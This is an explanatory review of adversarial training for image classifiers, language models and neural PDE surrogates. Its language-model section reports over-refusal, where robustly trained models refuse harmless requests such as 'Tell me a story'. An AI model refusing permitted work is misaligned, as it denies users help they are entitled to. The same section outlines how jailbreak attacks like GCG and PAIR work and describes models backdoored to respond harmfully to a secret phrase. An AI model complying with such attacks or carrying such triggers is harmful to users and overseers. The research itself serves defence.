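Researchers still disagree about the cause. They earlier attributed it to a loss that rises steeply when the weights change, a training objective that requires overly smooth predictions, and the use of cross-entropy in the attack. Lin proposes that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all happen because networks memorise particular training patterns too strongly. This fits the evidence that a constant supply of new images helps against robust overfitting.

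Catastrophic overfitting is harder to explain by memorisation of the training images. The collapsed CIFAR-10 network classified 91.3% of test images correctly after a step of 5/255, so what it had learned generalised to new images. If it memorised anything, it was probably the form of the attack. Lin's more specific account, in which the network learns shortcuts that give only the appearance of robustness, fits this result better.

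Weight averaging reduces robust overfitting with little extra computation. After each update, Pan and Yao's software updates a running average of the weights by combining 99.95% of the previous average with 0.05% of the new weights. The average mainly reflects the last 2,000 updates, or about five passes through CIFAR-10, and the developer uses the averaged network instead of the final one. With PGD training, averaging raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.4% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it added about 1% to the training time and lowered clean accuracy by three points.

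Both versions had already stopped at their best point on held-out images, so averaging improved on early stopping. Averaging also changes how the methods that need less computation compare with PGD. Without averaging, LIET is 5.7 points more robust than PGD on CIFAR-10, but with averaging it is half a point less robust.

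## Does the protection extend to changes the model was not trained on?

Adversarial training lowers the highest loss within one set of perturbations, and its objective does not include inputs outside that set. In practice, some protection carries over to similar sets, such as one with a somewhat larger limit in the same norm, but much less carries over to rotations, warped images or fog.

### Why protection can fail to carry over

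The changes an attacker is allowed to make determine which features a classifier can rely on. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a two-class problem with one strong feature, which is +1 or −1, and 10,000 weak ones. In this problem, a classifier that has to withstand small L-infinity changes relies on the strong feature and ignores the weak ones.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, added a different attacker to the same problem, one whose changes can have an L1 norm (the sum of their absolute values) of at most 2. That is enough to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, which defeats the classifier that relies on it. The weak features are now the safe ones, because their sum is typically about 300 or −300 and the attacker can shift it by at most 2.

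No classifier can do well against both attacks. After the L-infinity attack, an input labelled +1 usually has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. After the L1 attack, an input labelled −1 looks exactly the same. Any answer is therefore wrong for one of them, so the classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 already reaches that total. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar but slightly weaker result for L-infinity changes and small rotations or shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

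### Training on several sets at once

Photographs may be easier to defend, so Tramèr and Boneh also trained wide networks on CIFAR-10. Their L-infinity limit was 4/255, half the usual one. Their L1 limit allowed 2,000 colour steps in total. The L-infinity attacker could make 12,288 across the whole image, but the L1 attacker could concentrate all 2,000 on a few pixels.

To train on both sets, the software builds one adversarial example for each. It then trains on either the average of the two losses or only the higher one. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images. In the last column, the attacker picks the more damaging attack for each image.

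| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average loss | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, higher loss | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

One network could have reached 66.2% in the last column if the sets had not conflicted. Joint training came within about five percentage points of that, but the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of sets. The jointly trained networks had 100% accuracy on their training images, so the shortfall came from imperfect generalisation to new images, and more data might reduce it.

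L-infinity training gave almost no protection against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. The network's accuracy under the worst such change was about 9%, compared with 6% for an ordinary network. Training on both kinds of change raised accuracy to 65.7% when the attacker could choose either one. But an attacker can also mix them, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted colour change. Mixing them reduced accuracy to 56.0%, and on MNIST it reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

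Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes reduced accuracy by only three points. Tramèr and Boneh expected little effect from this mix because, in a linear model, combining half of each attack can't shift the score further than the more damaging attack at full strength.

Their worst result was on MNIST, the simplest dataset. Networks trained separately against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks had 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy against those respective attacks. The best network trained on all three had 52.4% accuracy against the worst of them, partly because training had led to gradient masking.

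### Attacks kept out of training

A defender can rarely list every attack in advance, so *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test made of six attacks that developers are asked not to train on. One attack uses the L1 norm and another warps the image. The rest alter the image's JPEG compression or add fog, snow or striped noise. The attacker optimises each change, for instance by choosing the brightness and direction of the snowflakes.

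The score for an attack adds up a network's accuracy at six strengths and divides it by the total that the best networks trained on that attack achieve. A score of 50 therefore means half the accuracy that direct training would give. These are results for a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with L-infinity limits in colour steps:

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | Average score on the six attacks |
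|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity 16 and L2 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Raising the L-infinity limit from 4 to 32 made the network look more robust in the usual test but made it less robust to the six other attacks. Lower clean accuracy can't fully explain this drop, since the jointly trained network in the last row had even lower clean accuracy and the highest average score. L2 training did better than L-infinity training and helped against every attack except fog. Joint training took twice as much computation as L2 training and raised the average score by 0.2 points.

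The scores probably overstate robustness, because the attacker had to make the model predict one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than making it predict any wrong class. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) also reports that training on warped images can reduce robustness to other changes. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later added eighteen new attacks to the benchmark in *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2024).

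Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, made a much larger comparison, of 706 robust models. They tested CIFAR-10 networks trained at the usual limit of 8/255 against six attacks not used in their training. Two of the attacks limit the change by its norm, to 12/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. The other four recolour the image, warp it, or keep the change small according to a perceptual distance, which compares images by a network's internal features.

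Robustness at 8/255 predicted robustness to the two norm attacks well. It had almost no relation to robustness against warping or against one of the perceptual attacks, so a network's place on the standard leaderboard says little about either. The choice of training set makes a large difference:

| Training | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | Two other norm attacks | Four remaining attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
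| L-infinity | 83.4% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 19.1% |
| Warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| Perceptual distance | 71.6% | 28.6% | 33.1% | 48.4% |
| L-infinity, L2, warping and recolouring | 86.8% | 39.9% | 41.7% | 25.0% |

The L-infinity network is a ResNet-18 and the others are ResNet-50s, so small differences mean little. The 48.4% for perceptual training also overstates its protection against unfamiliar changes, because two of the four attacks limit the same kind of distance that the network trained on.

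One method, HE, ranked 70th on the usual test but third when Li and colleagues included the unfamiliar attacks and shifted images. Its average accuracy under the six attacks was 46.2%, compared with 35.8% for the network that ranked first on the usual test. The attacks had fixed settings, so an attack designed against HE might reduce that lead.

Protection can also fail to transfer between changes of the same type. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50s on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric masks. The protection extended to masks of a new shape but not to masks in new colours. People identified masked images correctly more than 93% of the time, even at the highest opacity tested.

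### Fog, noise and other ordinary changes

Li and colleagues also kept the attack used in training and changed the images. They applied 15 corruptions, including blur, snow and noise, and used other datasets with the same classes. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it fell by 30 points with fog and 32 with reduced contrast. The images were attacked after these changes, so the figures don't measure how well a network copes with fog alone.

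The large drop is likely because fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixels, while the attacker can still change each value by 8/255. In a linear model without a constant term, halving every pixel value halves the margin, but the attacker can still shift the output by as much as before. On ImageNet, ten more points of robust accuracy on normal images brought only about one more point in fog.

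Li and colleagues report that more robust networks lose more when the images change, and describe this as diminishing returns. The robust accuracy of their top CIFAR-10 network fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, while that of the least robust one they list fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. The top network lost a slightly smaller proportion of its robust accuracy, though, at 37% against 42%. A method called HAT is among the exceptions to the general pattern, losing 46 points under Gaussian noise when the average loss was nine.

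If the fitted trend continued, even a network with perfect robust accuracy on normal images would reach only 66% on the changed CIFAR-10 images and 43% on the changed ImageNet images. Both estimates are rough because they extend a straight line far beyond the accuracy of any existing network.

When nobody attacks the images, a method designed for corrupted images can outperform adversarial training. CARD-Deck, one such method, had 83.5% accuracy on the changed CIFAR-10 images, compared with 76.0% for the best adversarially trained network. But when normal images were attacked, CARD-Deck's accuracy was only 1.0%. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) likewise finds that, within one architecture, robustness to attacks trades off against robustness to natural changes.

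*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) helps explain why reports on this question conflict. It tested networks on neighbouring video frames, which look nearly the same to a person. On one collection of frames, adversarially trained networks were 6.7 points more accurate than their clean accuracy would predict. But adversarial training had lowered that clean accuracy, and ResNet-50s trained this way still scored 8.5 points below ordinary ones on the same frames.

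### Uneven protection across classes

Average robust accuracy can also hide large differences between classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021), Han Xu and colleagues reported that a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 had 93% clean accuracy and 67% accuracy under PGD on cars, but only 65% and 17% on cats. The training set has equally many images of each class, and ordinary training didn't produce a comparable gap. Cats resemble dogs and other animals in the dataset, so a permitted change is probably more likely to move a cat image across a decision boundary.

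Xu and colleagues' correction limits how far each class's error may exceed the average. When a class exceeds the limit, training gives its images more weight, much as the multiplier in the constrained objective puts more weight on clean loss. The extra weight mainly reduces errors on clean images, so the method also trains the weaker class on larger perturbations to reduce errors that appear only under attack. They report that this narrows the gap between classes. A developer who cares about the worst class has to measure it separately, since the method can improve that class while average accuracy stays the same or falls.

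### Patterns that people do not see

Networks trained to resist a set of changes remain easy to fool with changes outside that set, and often with changes inside it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) explains this vulnerability by arguing that images contain faint patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice. A network trained only for accuracy uses these patterns, and an attacker can make a small change to the image so that they indicate the wrong class.

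Their main experiment used deliberately wrong labels. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. For example, an image that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "ship". Although the labels looked random to a person, a new network trained on these images classified about 63% of normal, unaltered test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%.

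Only the perturbations consistently linked the altered images to their labels, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real ships. In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so what people could see consistently pointed to the wrong class. The new network still reached about 44% accuracy.

This account fits the poor transfer between perturbation sets. Adversarial training discourages the use of patterns that the attack used in training can reverse, but the network can still use patterns that only a rotation or a warp would disturb. The experiment shows that such patterns exist and are useful, but not that they cause every adversarial example, and it can't show how many remain in a network after adversarial training.

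### Counting dimensions

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation. It considers the region of input space containing every input that a network classifies as, say, a cat with at least 90% probability. If this region extends in nearly every direction, a picture of anything else is likely to lie close to it, and a small change can then make the network classify that picture as a cat.

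To sample the region, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the network is 90% confident. They repeat this up to a million times and measure how widely the resulting images spread. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the images along their principal directions, the effective dimension is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three equal variances give a dimension of 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5, because most of the spread is in one direction.

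An ordinary WideResNet on CIFAR-10 scored about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The photographs in a single class scored about 10, or about 20 by a second method based on distances between neighbouring samples. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, similarly scored above 135,000 out of 150,528, both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of meaningless letters.

Salvatore and colleagues then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from an ordinary one to some of the most robust on the public leaderboard. The effective dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 in the most robust networks. The search also had to move further from the starting noise to reach the region in networks with a lower dimension. For most classes the resulting images still looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. In two of these networks, the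 recognisable images came from the classes with the lowest dimensions, which ranged from 80 to 307. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same overall trend.

The correlation is clear, but part of it comes from how the samples are generated. A million images of pure random noise would have a dimension of about 3,063 by the formula above. The ordinary network's 3,060 is almost the same because the search barely has to change the noise before the network becomes confident. When a network requires larger changes, the images can become more alike, which lowers the dimension. The dimension and the distance from the noise are therefore not independent evidence, since both partly measure how easily a network becomes confident about an arbitrary input.

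The comparisons also aren't quite between equivalent quantities. A 90% confidence threshold is below an ordinary network's usual confidence on test images but well above the 60% to 70% typical of robust networks. The figure of 10 to 20 describes actual photographs, but people would also recognise a cat in many images that no camera has produced.

Salvatore and colleagues base the causal claim on a simplified model in which the region is an ellipsoid placed at random in the input space. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from near zero to 3,072, its average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. But a squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, four times the largest change an attacker can make at 8/255. The model therefore explains why a region with more dimensions is closer, but not why it is close enough for an attack.

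They also argue that predictive patterns can't be the only cause of adversarial examples, because robust networks shrink the whole region instead of just ignoring certain features. But the two explanations are compatible. A network that no longer responds to thousands of faint patterns needs larger and more coordinated changes before it becomes confident, which would also reduce the measured dimension.

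The 18 networks differ in size, training data and method, any of which could affect both dimension and robustness. A direct test of cause would train a network specifically to lower its dimension and then attack it, which Salvatore and colleagues didn't do. The test should also include attacks other than L-infinity ones. If a smaller region protected images in general, networks with higher L-infinity robustness should also resist warping better, but Li and colleagues found almost no such relation.

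## Does adversarial training carry over to language models?

Adversarial training makes language models harder to trick into producing harmful text, but it often makes them refuse harmless requests too. Researchers have had to adapt the method because text has no obvious equivalent of a colour change of 8/255, and a request has no single correct answer.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its response one token at a time. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests. An attacker rewords such a request or adds text to it until the model complies. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response, usually as judged by another language model.

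Counting changed tokens is a poor way to define a small perturbation, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewording can preserve it. One common perturbation set instead allows the attacker to add any suffix of a fixed length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ suffixes of ten tokens. PGD can't search them directly, because it moves in small continuous steps and tokens are discrete. The attacker can only use the gradient to identify promising replacements, and then has to test them one by one.

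### A loss with three terms

An attack on an image classifier usually raises the loss on the correct label. An attack on a language model usually tries to make one particular harmful response more likely. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the training objective as

min over θ of E [ −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) ] − E [ log p(y′ | x′) ].

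In the first average, x is a harmful request, δ is the attack, y is a refusal such as "Sorry, I can't do that", and ŷ is the harmful response. Its two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful response less likely. The second average covers ordinary requests x′ with good answers y′ and no attack. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced this kind of loss in 2024, found that without the last term a model could end up refusing everything.

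In a simplified example, suppose an attacked model gives the refusal a probability of 20% and the harmful response 60%. The first two terms add up to 1.10. If training changes these probabilities to 90% and 1%, the sum falls to −4.50. Cutting the harmful response from 1% to 0.01% would lower the sum by another 4.61, although the model's behaviour would hardly change. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the harmful-response term tended to dominate training, and that models then stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore almost switch off each of the first two terms once it is low enough, and train on seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

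Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary examples because it sets a finite target. At a typical setting, the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful response's probability under attack should be about 7.4 times what it was in the original model without an attack. Going beyond the target raises the loss again.

### Training on prompts found by search

Mazeika and colleagues' R2D2 method uses the GCG attack to search for harmful suffixes during training. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that each adversarial example takes 2,565 forward and five backward passes, because the search tests about 500 candidates at every step. The whole training takes 166 million passes, about 700 times as many as CAT, Xhonneux and colleagues' embedding method.

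R2D2 and CAT differ much less in cost than in pass counts. *MixAT* (2025) puts the cost of training Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, at $192 for R2D2 and $20 for CAT. Pass counts don't reflect that hardware can test many suffixes in parallel, which probably explains much of the discrepancy.

R2D2 protects best against the kind of attack it trains on. In the *MixAT* tests, it cut the success rate of GCG on Zephyr-7B from 85% to zero, but cut the success rate of persuasive rewordings only from 87.5% to 65%.

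### Perturbing the embeddings

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Embeddings can change by any amount, so CAT runs ten steps of PGD on them. It changes each token's embedding separately and limits the L2 size of each change to a small fraction of the average embedding's size.

Most of the altered embeddings don't correspond to any token, so nobody could type them. Training on them still helps against typed attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues report that CAT lowered GCG's success rate on Mistral-7B from 87.5% to 17.5%. It lowered the success rate of PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request, only from 90% to 77.5%. These rates come from 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points.

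The gain seems to come from the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models similarly but without them, GCG's success rate changed by at most one request in 40. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies a sample of only about four models.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation based on a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from the examples in its prompt. They prove an upper limit on its error when an attacker alters M of the N examples by up to ρ each. The main term is proportional to

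(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴).

ε is the size of the embedding perturbations in training, and the σ values measure how much the trained embedding layer stretches its input in different directions. If the σ values stay the same, a larger ε lowers the upper limit on the error, even though the attacker changes the inputs rather than the embeddings. But training with a larger ε may also change the σ values, and the limit can fall without the actual error falling. The proof makes the transfer to typed attacks plausible but doesn't establish it for real language models.

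### Perturbing the activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the intermediate values that pass between a network's layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, reason that these values represent more abstract concepts, so perturbing them during training might suppress a harmful behaviour however the attacker words the request. They use PGD to perturb four layers at once, each with its own L2 limit, and perturb only the positions that hold the user's request.

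In the targeted version, the attack makes a specific harmful response more likely. In the older, untargeted version, the attack only makes the desired response less likely, and training this way protected much less well against some attacks. To preserve ordinary behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues either also train on ordinary conversations or penalise the KL divergence between the new model's predictions and the original's. The penalty generally worked better.

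On Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded less often after latent adversarial training (LAT) combined with embedding perturbations than after ordinary refusal training. The success rate was 0.9% instead of 3.9% for the GCG attack, and 3.3% instead of 14.3% for PAIR. The combined method took nine times as much computation. It lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%, but the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests.

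LAT can also help when nobody knows which input causes the harmful behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on five models that other researchers had trained to respond harmfully whenever a secret phrase appeared. Ordinary training on preferred responses did little to remove this behaviour, but adding LAT greatly reduced it for every phrase, even though they didn't use the phrases in training.

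*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a larger change to the activations by removing the internal directions known to produce refusals, then training the model to refuse without them. If an attacker disables one refusal mechanism, another should still work.

### How well do the methods hold up?

A model can resist one attack but not another, so *MixAT* counts a harmful request as resisted only if the plain request and six kinds of attack all fail. The paper's own training method, also called MixAT, uses another language model to reword half of the harmful requests, then perturbs the embeddings of all of them. The table gives some of the results. The 250 harmless requests come from XSTest, a set designed to expose unnecessary refusals.

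| Model | Training | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original model | 100.0% | 98.8% | – |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| Zephyr-7B | LAT with KL penalty | 97.5% | 93.2% | $8 |
| Zephyr-7B | LAT with ordinary examples | 52.5% | 38.4% | $8 |
| Zephyr-7B | Rewordings only | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
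| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original model | 90.0% | 98.0% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% | $32 |
| Llama-3-8B | LAT, developers' own version | 40.0% | 63.6% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% | $22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original model | 100.0% | 98.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | CAT | 82.5% | 42.0% | $113 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MixAT | 7.5% | 47.2% | $53 |

CAT on Llama-3-8B shows why the combined measure matters. GCG succeeded on only 7.5% of requests, but PAIR succeeded on 70%.

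MixAT is clearly the most robust method in this comparison, although the test favours it because several of the attacks reword the request and MixAT trains on rewordings. LAT's results are the least certain, because the *MixAT* researchers couldn't reproduce the robustness of its published Llama-3 model with the public code. The attack figures again come from only 40 requests. When the model chose its words more randomly, the average success rate hardly changed, but an attacker who tried ten times was more likely to get at least one harmful response.

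Generating the attacks during training also helped. When the researchers instead generated them all beforehand on the original Llama-3-8B, the combined attack success rate after training was 52.5% rather than 25%.

### Refusing harmless requests

In the table, MixAT reduces the share of harmless requests that Llama-3-8B answers from 98% to 40%. The model's MMLU score falls only from 60.8% to 59.1%, so a developer who relied on that test would miss most of the damage.

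Such tests often leave out the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user, and robust models may refuse mainly when that formatting is present. When Xhonneux and colleagues restored it, R2D2's model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and a Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217, while the original model refused none.

They trace some of the refusals to the training data, in which harmful requests tend to be blunt commands. The model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely. It had partly learned to recognise a style of request, which also made it vulnerable to harmful requests in a different style.

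Answers can get worse even when the model doesn't refuse. Fu and Wang had a judge model compare each model's answers with those of an older reference model. Mistral-7B won 91% of these comparisons before CAT and 16% afterwards, while GCG's success rate fell from 75% to 7%. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell much less, from 91% to 77%.

Fu and Wang's own method, ER-CAT, adds a penalty that makes the σ values more alike. It raised Mistral-7B's win rate to 29% and Vicuna-7B's from 37% to 65%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 46% to 30%. They also gave the attack terms a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, so the penalty may not explain the improved answers. Changing the strength of the penalty made little difference.

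Other recent methods have the same difficulty. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) add WARDEN to existing methods to give more weight to the adversarial examples with the highest loss. Adding it to CAPO cut the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B from 44% to 21%. One version reduced the rate on Llama-3-8B to zero, but that model answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless requests. A second version kept usefulness close to CAT's and lowered the attack success rate from 6.25% to 4.5%.

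*CHASE* (2026) trains a model against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to reword requests. The defended model refuses more than 70% of harmless prompts that use figurative language, ask about fictional characters' privacy, or describe a game or story. *CHASE* argues that refusing these prompts is also the method's strength, because attackers often use such framings. That may be true, but it means the model responds partly to how these requests are framed instead of to what they ask for.

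Models that refuse more often aren't necessarily safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. Airavata, for example, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. But the models differ in many ways, so the result doesn't show that a developer can make a given model more robust without adding refusals. Amplifying the weight changes made by MixAT training reduced successful attacks further but caused many more refusals.

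Training a model to reason about a request may improve the trade-off between robustness and unnecessary refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains models to consider harmful interpretations without letting them determine the answer. The paper reports fewer unnecessary refusals than an earlier reasoning method and better resistance to attacks on the reasoning itself.

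### Does a larger model help?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They mostly turned the models into classifiers, such as spam detectors, so that a successful attack was easy to define.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG's success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest model to under 20% against one with 12 billion parameters. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

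Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds, adding 200 newly attacked examples to a pool each time and training on a mixture of clean and attacked text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most of the image experiments. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

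Robustness to GCG suffixes carried over to a weaker suffix attack at every model size. Larger models also kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted the adversarial text shortly before the end of the prompt, but smaller models kept less. No model was reliably protected when the attacker put the text at the start.

At every model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate by less than doubling their own. Larger models increased the computation needed for attacks relative to defence, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. They trained on GCG attacks, and note that methods requiring less computation, such as LAT, might also help the defender.

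## What does robustness mean when the correct answer changes with the input?

An image classifier should give the same answer throughout the perturbation set, because a small change to a photograph usually leaves its label the same. For many scientific models, the correct answer changes with the input. Heating one end of a metal rod by another degree, for example, changes the rod's temperatures a minute later, so a model whose prediction stayed the same would be wrong.

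### Solvers and the networks that replace them

A differential equation relates a quantity to its own rates of change. For the temperature u of a rod, the heat equation is

u_t = α · u_xx,

where u_t is the rate of change over time, u_xx is the curvature of the temperature along the rod, and α depends on the material. A solver is a program that computes an approximate solution, usually by dividing space into a grid and time into short steps. Sun (2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, uses solvers for three standard test problems. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of a flow that can form steep fronts, the solver takes 1,000 steps on a line of 1,024 points. For the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion in two dimensions, it takes 4,000 steps on a grid of 256 by 256 points. The third problem, Darcy flow, describes a fluid seeping through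 a porous material. It has no time steps.

A surrogate is a learned model that replaces the solver and runs faster. The surrogates here are mostly neural operators, which take a whole function as input, such as the initial state of a flow, and return the solution in one pass. In one of Sun's timings on Burgers' equation, the network took 0.003 seconds and the solver took 0.16.

Neural operators usually learn from solutions that a solver has computed. Physics-informed training instead uses the equation, minimising the residual, which is the amount by which a proposed solution fails to satisfy it. For the heat equation, the residual at each point is u_t − α · u_xx, and training adds similar terms for the boundary and initial conditions. A physics-informed neural network represents a single solution, taking a position and a time as input and returning the value there. A physics-informed neural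 operator also accepts new input functions.

### Three targets for an attack

Sun distinguishes three quantities that an attack on a surrogate could maximise. With F for the surrogate, G for the solver, x for the input and δ for the change, they are:

- the change in the output, ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖;
- the distance from the old solution, ‖F(x + δ) − G(x)‖;
- the distance from the new solution, ‖F(x + δ) − G(x + δ)‖.

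Suppose the solver returns 3x and the surrogate returns 3.1x. When the input rises from 1 to 1.1, the solver's output rises from 3 to 3.3 and the surrogate's from 3.1 to 3.41. The table compares this surrogate with a perfect one and with one that always returns 3.

| Surrogate | Change in output | Distance from old solution | Distance from new solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1x | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
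| 3x (perfect) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Always 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The perfect surrogate ranks first only when we measure distance from the new solution, because the other two measures favour a surrogate that ignores its input. *StablePDENet* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about penalties on the change in output. Some physical systems, such as a structure driven near its resonant frequency, respond strongly to small changes, so a surrogate that responds weakly to those changes is inaccurate.

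A surrogate can also be robust without being accurate. If the correct answer is 3x and the surrogate returns 3x + 0.5, its error is 0.5 for every input, so no attack can increase it. Sun therefore measures accuracy by the error on the unaltered input, and robustness by how much an attack can increase that error. For the surrogate 3.1x, the attack above increases the error only from 0.10 to 0.11.

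### Attacking with the solver's gradient

To maximise the distance from the new solution, an attack has to account for how both outputs change. The gradient of half the squared distance is

(J_F − J_G)ᵀ · ( F(x + δ) − G(x + δ) ),

where J_F and J_G are the tables of rates at which each output value changes with each input value. The software gets the surrogate's part by ordinary backpropagation. For the solver's part, it has to backpropagate through the whole numerical computation. A less expensive attack recomputes the solution at every step but leaves J_G out of the gradient.

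A two-input example shows how omitting J_G weakens the attack. The solver returns 3x₁ + x₂ and the surrogate returns 3x₁ + 1.5x₂, so the error is 0.5x₂. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the error is 0.5 and the full gradient is (0, 0.25). An attack with an L2 limit of 0.1 therefore changes only x₂ and raises the error to 0.55. Without J_G, the gradient is (1.5, 0.75). Most of the change then goes to x₁, which affects both outputs equally, and the error reaches only 0.522.

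Sun ran such attacks on Fourier neural operators, a common design. For Burgers and Navier–Stokes, the attacker changes the initial flow within an L2 limit. For Darcy flow, each grid cell of the material has a permeability of either 3 or 12. The attacker may switch a limited number of cells, so every altered input is still a valid material. The table gives the average distance between the model's prediction and the new solution at the largest limits tested. The scales differ between equations, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

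| Equation | Attack on change in output | On distance from old solution | On distance from new solution | On residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 | – |
| Darcy flow | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 | 0.025 |
| Navier–Stokes | 190.8 | 88.6 | 324.6 | – |

On one Navier–Stokes input that Sun shows in detail, the attack raised the error about 7.6-fold, from 34.82 to 263.9. The perturbed flow was still a valid initial state with its own solution, but the surrogate no longer predicted that solution accurately.

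Most of the attack's strength comes from the solver's gradient, J_G. In a second set of Burgers tests, the full attack produced an average squared error of 7.1 (in units of 10⁻⁴). A version that recomputed the solution but left out J_G reached 0.9, no better than an attack on the change in output. A version that looked up the nearest of 20,000 stored solutions, an approach based on earlier work by Adesoji and Chen, reached 1.8. At the largest Navier–Stokes limit, however, a version that left out part of the solver's gradient did slightly better on average than the full attack, with 329.9 against 324.6.

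Sun's explanation matches the two-input example. The surrogate and the solver can both respond most strongly to the same input changes, so an attack that follows only the surrogate's gradient uses much of its allowed perturbation on changes that affect both. The input changes that affect them differently are often more oscillatory, and in the Burgers and Navier–Stokes tests the full attack produced visibly finer ripples than the other attacks.

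### Training on attacked inputs with new solutions

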